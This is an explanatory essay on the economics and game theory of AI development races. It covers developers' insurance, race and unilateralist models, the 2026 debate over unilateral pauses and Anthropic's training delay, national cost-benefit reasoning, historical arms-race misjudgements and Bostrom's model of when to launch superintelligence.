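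AI developers might struggle to buy even that much insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. A month later the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. By then, though, some insurers at Lloyd's of London were selling cover for mistakes by business chatbots.

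The difference makes sense because insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. If one airline's chatbot promises customers the wrong refund, the loss is an ordinary insurable one, but a flaw in a model that thousands of firms use could produce thousands of claims in a day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not one mistake by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once.

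Compulsory insurance would become a ban if no insurer would sell the policy. The ban would be right if insurers had judged the danger correctly. But an insurer that refuses to cover a harmless model loses only a premium, while patients and customers lose the model, so insurers could raise too many false alarms. A government could promise to cover losses above some limit, as some do for terrorism, but then taxpayers would carry the part of the risk that the company was supposed to count. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep liability, and both think it can't ensure safety on its own.

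### Racing when everyone shares the disaster

Even a company that bore the full cost of a disaster might take too many risks for fear of losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

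A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε / µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since the AI has to work for the win to matter, so the expected gain is ε × se / µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so it costs ε / n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

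s = µ / (en)

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ / (en), or zero if µ is at least en. Here µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. Disaster becomes less likely as µ rises and more likely as enmity or the number of teams rises.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ at 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

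| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that discovers it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Publishing how capable each company's models are may therefore help the public judge the danger while pushing the companies to take more risks.

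The formulas also show that the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 50% if one of five teams drops out, assuming full enmity between teams and no knowledge of any team's capability. But the team that leaves gets nothing, because it places no value on a rival's success. If it stays, it has a 1 in 5 chance of winning and a 40% chance that its AI then works, which gives it an 8% chance of success overall. So it stays, which raises the risk to everyone else by ten percentage points.

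At an enmity of 0.5, however, leaving is worth slightly more than staying (0.50 versus 0.48), because the remaining four teams would take full precautions. A company that cares about a good outcome nearly as much as about winning could therefore do better by its own measure if it quit.

This model ignores some differences between real companies. In the version where no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all the teams choose the same level of safety, so a careful team can't lose the lead to a reckless one. Opponents of a *unilateral pause*, in which one company or country stops capability work without waiting for others, fear that the lead will pass to a less careful developer.

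### When well-meaning companies disagree

Companies can also be too bold when none of them is selfish. Suppose five companies can each release a similar model, and the model is in fact dangerous. Each company studies it honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one company releases the model, and a single release is enough to cause harm. With ten companies, the chance of a release is 65%.

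Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula 1 − (1 − p)^N for the probability that at least one of N actors makes the mistake, if each has a probability p of making it. The most optimistic member's opinion is enough for the group to act, however sensible the average opinion is. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia. Many people could have brought rabbits there, and Austin imported a few in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

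The 41% figure depends heavily on the companies' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, the chance of a release would be only 10%, but all five would then release the model at once. AI companies publish and borrow each other's tests, so the true figure for a case like this is probably between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. One way is to demand stronger evidence. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad before anyone evaluates it, and each person's estimate of its value has a typical error of 1. If only one person could go ahead, they should do so when their estimate is above 0. With two such people, the best cut-off is 0.54, and with four it is 1. In practice, a company could ask whether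 it would still release its model after learning that every competitor had judged the same model too dangerous.

Companies could also share their evidence and try to agree. This would be easier if they could share evidence of danger without revealing how close they are to overtaking each other, since the race model suggests that revealing their relative positions would usually make matters worse.

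The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block a joint plan. If a pause needs all five companies, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the pause a mistake, the pause fails 41% of the time. Honest disagreement makes the industry more likely to miss threats, because any one company can expose everyone to a dangerous technology but none can pause for the others.

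### Should a careful company stop alone?

In autumn 2026, people who all thought AI might kill everyone argued about whether a company that shares their fear should stop work unilaterally. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which argues against the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", or SURA. As he describes it, SURA means that a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it, and that its safety-minded employees should quit.

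Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Plan C is his fallback if that pause never comes. The companies that take safety most seriously would build up a lead over the others, then pause together just before their AI became superintelligent. They would "burn the lead" by using the time to make the AI safe, with help from very advanced models, and then release it just before a less careful rival caught up. If the careful companies stop now, they won't have a lead to burn. Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous, but he can't think of a better one if the race continues.

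In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argues that a company can put more money and time into safety when it is ahead. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks that for at least the next three years AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone, which makes stopping now look more like a false alarm. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent of it.

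Three days later, Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had picked the weakest kind of pause to attack. In the version Irving supports, a company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It moves the affected staff to safety work and products instead of losing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition later so that others can join. If nobody else pauses, it resumes training.

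If a company can resume after pausing, it can reduce the risk of disaster with a lower chance that others will join the pause. In an invented example, a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it keeps going and finishes first. A less careful rival would have a 15% chance, and a pause by everyone would cut the risk to 4%. If the careful company stops for good, the rival takes over unless the others stop too, so stopping reduces the risk only if there is at least about a 45% chance that they will. If the company instead resumes when others don't follow, and has lost only enough of its lead to raise the risk from 10% to 11%, a chance of about 14% is enough.

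Alexander treats a conditional pause as easier to ask of a company. Irving disagrees, because the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. A competitor might announce a pause but quietly continue small experiments. Companies rarely make large decisions on such ambiguous evidence.

The argument for staying ahead also depends on the leader not speeding everyone else up. Amodei hopes that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because employees and customers demand them. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says a company can influence its competitors to some extent even from behind. If a leader's progress speeds up its rivals, they would slow down somewhat when it paused, and pausing would reduce safety less than Decker supposes.

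Nobody knows how large the careful companies' lead would be if they chose to slow down. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be under a month. A lead that short would weaken both sides' plans. Plan C would leave only weeks to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years, and a company that paused alone for two months would lose first place.

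Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to a group deciding that "we are the good guys" and building dangerous technology before the bad guys do. Every competitor can reason the same way and call itself careful. Alexander replied that his first choice is a pause by everyone and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

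The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. But he agrees that a global pause probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. He doesn't think people have to choose between the plans, because many of the same actions help both. He says extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to help it slightly on balance.

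### Anthropic's voluntary delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

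Anthropic also promised a *waiting period* as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The delay is more limited than Irving's pause because smaller-scale research continues. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time. The delay does include the staff transfer Irving recommends. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others.

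Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Investors may have been reacting to something other than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours from the preceding weekend that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution, though it counts against the idea that any delay will scare them away.

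The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up as AI research becomes automated | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
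| Waiting period of 60–90 days, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5–5 months later |

The last row is based on the generous assumption that the waiting period applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, and thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. That estimate is so short because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies again to each new model.

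These estimates measure only lost time. Anthropic says it is delaying to protect its models from theft and make them behave better. Two or three days could matter a great deal if that work succeeds, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it will. Lifland would rather give the government the power to block dangerous training than trust companies to weigh the risks accurately on the public's behalf.

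Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is much harsher. He had earlier compared the AI industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first call for a slowdown to a proposal to drive at 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises the proposed speed from 50 to 85. He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, waiting 14 days each time gives humanity 84 more days. He calls this optimistic, because there may be fewer generations left and the calculation assumes that all progress stops during the wait.

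Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer waiting period unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. Alexander would reply that a company stopping alone may not delay anything, because someone else will build the same system a few months later. That reply is weaker against a 60-day wait than against stopping for good. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are up to a few months apart, the company in front could sometimes wait 60 days and stay there. If the wait put it behind, it would lose sales as well as its lead, while people outside the company might gain a little time.

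## What one country counts, and the argument for racing

A company can ignore most of the people a disaster would hurt, but a government answers to everyone in its country. In a *cost-benefit analysis*, government officials put a dollar value on a proposed rule's effects, including the deaths it would prevent, and compare that with the rule's cost. Economists who apply this method to AI find that it supports heavy spending on precautions, even if officials count only their own country's losses. Supporters of racing also focus on one country's losses, but the loss they fear is defeat by a rival.

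### The price of a small risk

Officials use the *value of a statistical life* to put a dollar value on preventing a death. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to reduce their own risk slightly. They ask people directly, or look at the extra pay for dangerous jobs and at spending on smoke alarms and bike helmets. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the 2025 value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year for prices and incomes. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not how much they would accept in exchange for certain death.

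In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

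They then consider a package of precautions that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade and reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefits work out as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
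- Officials value future benefits less than present ones. At a discount rate of 7% a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.
- About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are alive today.

So the package's benefits exceed its cost even if the government counts only its own living citizens. Most of the inputs are cautious, and with Shulman and Thornley's best guess, a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than five times the cost. But the size of the reduction is a judgment, which they defend by saying that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 versions of the world. With their other cautious inputs, the package would cost more than it is worth to living Americans if the true reduction were below about 0.08 points. No more than $10 billion of the package is for AI, all of it for research on safety and governance. The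 calculation is a good argument for funding that research, but it can't show whether a government should stop companies from training models, which would cost far more.

### How much to spend on AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and values each life at $10 million. An American should then be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove the risk. That is more than a year's output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the payment comes to 5–10% of income annually, without allowing for precautions that don't work. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

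To allow for precautions that don't work, Jones models one typical person who splits income between consumption and safety. When the best share to spend on safety, s, is small, it is roughly

s ≈ φ × δ × V − 1 / (ξ × T)

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and V is the value of a life in years of consumption. T is the number of years until the danger arrives. ξ measures how well spending works, as the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. In his main case δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is 10 and V is about 120, after adjusting for age and discounting. The formula gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40% of GDP. This is too large for the approximation to hold, and the exact answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

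| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and in about two-thirds of the runs it was best to spend at least 1%. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

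A third of the simulations favoured spending nothing, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets in the headline figures, because nobody has measured ξ, the effectiveness of spending. If safety research is short of ideas or time more than money, as it might be, the tenth billion would achieve very little.

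Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI anyway, so he doesn't ask whether to delay it. The typical person in his model also has no rivals. If nine-tenths of the danger came from foreign projects that American money couldn't make safer, φ would be at most 0.1, and under his other main assumptions the best amount to spend would be zero. A government that worries mainly about a foreign AI could therefore accept Jones's method and still refuse to pay for safety at home.

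### The other 96%

The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion people and everyone faced the same risk, about 183 million of the dead would be American. An analyst who counted only Americans would leave out more than 96% of the deaths.

This omission matters only when a precaution costs more than it is worth to Americans alone. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious figures it is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States wouldn't buy it alone, though a group of countries that split the bill would. Without such a group, all governments can fail to act on the threat even if each calculates its own costs and benefits correctly.

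American officials have sometimes counted effects on people in other countries. The Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes 2023 guidance instructing US agencies to consider, in some cases, a rule's effects on noncitizens living abroad. President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that guidance in January 2025.

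People in countries without a frontier company share the danger but have little say over it. In the same catastrophe, Nigeria would lose nearly 130 million of its about 230 million people, yet Nigerians can't vote for the American or Chinese officials who could stop a training run. Their government could spend heavily on safety research, but it couldn't make a foreign company use the results.

### Racing as a way to avoid a missed threat

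The argument for racing has the same national scope, but the missed threat is now a rival country that builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate everyone else. Trump expressed this fear in September 2026 when he said "whoever wins AI, wins", as reported in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Fear that a rival will build superintelligence can justify racing even for a government that knows the technology might kill everyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), which argues against racing, gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and then either China loses control or the United States is at China's mercy. American leaders consider being at China's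 mercy as bad as a loss of control, so they prefer the 10% risk.

The action threshold applies here too. Racing carries a 10% chance of extinction whether or not China would have built anything. If a Chinese project is as bad as extinction, the threshold for racing is a 10% chance of such a project, and 20% is well above that. But someone in Brazil may think that a Chinese project would on average be only a quarter as bad as extinction. For that person the threshold is 40%, and the same 20% is below it, so the American project isn't worth its risk. An American could reach the same conclusion. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said that slavery under the Nazis would have been better than a chance of ending humanity.

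### A game with two countries

The example treats China's choice as fixed, but China may race because the United States does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race or pause. It puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the model, pausing is completely safe but slower, and a country that pauses can still finish first.

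A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the choice works. The two countries are equally capable. A safe win is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, whoever causes it. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it finishes first nine times in ten. A country's average results are then:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
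|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| The country races | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is below about 2, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would do better if both paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. If C is between about 2 and 22, each country does best by copying the other, so both may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 22, a country should pause even if its rival races, because a second racer adds to the danger.

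The value of C depends on how a government compares catastrophe with defeat. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, because the winner shares the benefits, the two cut-offs fall to about 0.5 and 10. Racing is therefore most attractive to a government that thinks the winner takes everything and that a catastrophe wouldn't be much worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues find that a government also has more reason to race if it believes its rival is very close, or if it is confident that superintelligence is possible, since a country that doubts this has less to gain from racing.

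They also find a lopsided case, which they call "Subversion". The leading country fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, so it pauses. The country behind sees a chance to overtake and races. Here the leader's caution helps its rival, as supporters of racing predict.

Roussel and colleagues think that C is rising in people's minds and that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the players in the model are governments, and the American president has dismissed such fears. The model also favors pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the danger. Neither version gives any weight to people outside the two countries. A Nigerian who doesn't care which country wins would want both to pause at any C above zero.

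### The Manhattan Trap and the best reply to it

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race for human-level AI. In reply, Katzke and Futerman accept the premise behind such a race, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that if this is true, racing is far more dangerous than its supporters admit.

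If a rival believed this, it would see the American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project finished. A project that size would be hard to hide. If spies could steal the results, the rival would keep up and the United States would gain nothing by racing, but if they couldn't, the rival would be more tempted to attack. Such a war would harm people well beyond the two racing countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, and Taiwan's people would be among the first to suffer.

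The premise also makes losing control worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. It would have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead before rivals could respond, which leaves little time to test ways of controlling it. Even a well-controlled system would give its few operators power over everyone else in their own country, so American democracy could end even if the United States won the race.

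Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if there is more than an 11% chance that the rival will hold back. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be above 50%. The conclusion therefore depends on how little a country gains by winning alone, which supporters of racing dispute.

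The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that danger deters only governments that believe in it. In the two-country game, a government with a low C races even if it is certain that its rival will pause, so better communication and inspections wouldn't change its mind. One such government is enough to prevent a mutual pause. A government can also race without accepting the premise, because it expects ordinary economic and military benefits from better AI. Katzke and Futerman answer that a country can pursue a general technological lead without a superintelligence project, and that inspectors could easily distinguish the two. This is harder to believe now than it was in 2024, because the companies closest to superintelligence are getting there by improving general-purpose models that they sell to the public.

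The reply is good evidence that a promise of restraint can't be unconditional, but weaker evidence against a short slowdown by the leading country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. The United States could slow down for part of that year and speed up again if China came close. Racing might also shorten the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, and China could steal each advance soon after it appeared.

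### How Beijing heard the call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. He said that pacing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation, and that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

Chinese officials responded mainly to the second half. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and help nobody. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. The state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook.

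The paper also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

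Xiang's objection would have force even if Amodei's motives were pure. If the country that is behind pauses while its rival restricts its access to chips, it accepts second place, so it will agree only if it fears catastrophe much more than the leader does. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question was what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also cut off China's computing power.

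Chinese leaders had acknowledged the danger. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI. Washington was at least as reluctant as Beijing to slow down. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Trump says the United States is leading China and that he wants "to keep it that way".

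Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A channel for talks is far from a slowdown, but each side could use it to find out whether the other is as determined to race as it fears.

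### The German atomic bomb

Countries have misjudged their rivals before. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany, and its scientists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had stayed in Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

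The German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and handed the research back to civilians. Heisenberg and his colleagues kept working on a small reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Allied investigators learned how far behind the Germans were in November 1944, when they found a physicist's papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project had more than 100,000 workers and the bomb was less than a year away. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that there was no German bomb to beat, but almost everyone else stayed.

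American taxpayers spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suffered far more, though the United States had never been racing Japan to build the bomb. Estimates of the deaths by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. New Mexicans who lived downwind of the first test did not become eligible for compensation until Congress acted in 2025. Soviet spies also copied much of the work, so the race against Germany helped the Soviet Union build a bomb by 1949.

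The decision of 1942 was still defensible, because a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one could justify the project. The evidence against a German bomb arrived late, and by then American leaders had other uses for their own bomb. Historians still dispute whether the bombings shortened the war and saved lives overall. The comparison with AI is also loose because China's progress is much easier to see than Germany's was. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can test, and those models are only months behind American ones.

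### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which proved that it had a rocket powerful enough to reach America. The next year, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

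The gap favoured the United States. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States had dozens of missiles by then, and more aboard submarines.

The United States kept building missiles after it learned the truth, and by 1967, under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That year Robert McNamara, defense secretary to both presidents, said that the American advantage was larger than the country had planned or needed. Taxpayers in both countries paid, since the Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own. Many historians think that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness. If so, people all over the world bore some of the risk, and most of them had no vote in either country.

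Satellites can photograph missile launchers but not the abilities of an unreleased AI model, so a false alarm about a rival's AI could last longer than one about missiles. A country with fewer missiles could also still deter an attack, whereas supporters of an AI race think that second place may be worthless. If they are right, underestimating a rival is more dangerous today than it was in 1960.

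Governments make that mistake too. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most probably have their first bomb in mid-1953.

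## What humanity counts: people alive today and future generations

Counting everyone on Earth avoids favouring one country but leaves open whether to count people who haven't been born. On a *person-affecting view*, the only interests that matter are those of people who exist or will exist whatever we decide. On an *impersonal view*, the good lives that possible future people could have also matter, so human extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the eight billion people alive today.

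The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out what counting or excluding future generations implies about delaying technology. In 2003 he included them and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026 he counted only people alive today and found that humanity might do best to build superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of extinction.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people alive today are also at risk if nobody builds one.

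His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy when

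(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If success extended the average person's remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The action threshold leads to the same conclusions. If a safe superintelligence is never launched, that is a false alarm, and each person loses 1,360 years of life. If a deadly one is launched, that is a missed threat, and each person loses 40. The threshold for refusing to launch is therefore 1,360 / (1,360 + 40), or 97%. With the shorter life extension, each person would lose only 20 years to a false alarm, and the threshold would be 20 / (20 + 40), or 33%.

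Bostrom's general condition also allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limits would rise from 97% to nearly 99% and from 33% to 67%.

Both quality weights have to be positive, so the formula can't represent a future worse than death. A long, bad life can also score higher than a short, good one. If life after the launch were only a tenth as good as life today but lasted 1,400 years, the formula would still justify a 71% risk of killing everyone.

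### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch later, after more work on safety. Waiting reduces the chance of disaster, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the delay that gives people alive today the longest expected life is

t* = (1 / r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the extinction risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, r is about 0.105. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

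Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. One year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also costs about two points. The gain and the cost almost cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. Other starting points give these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
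|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
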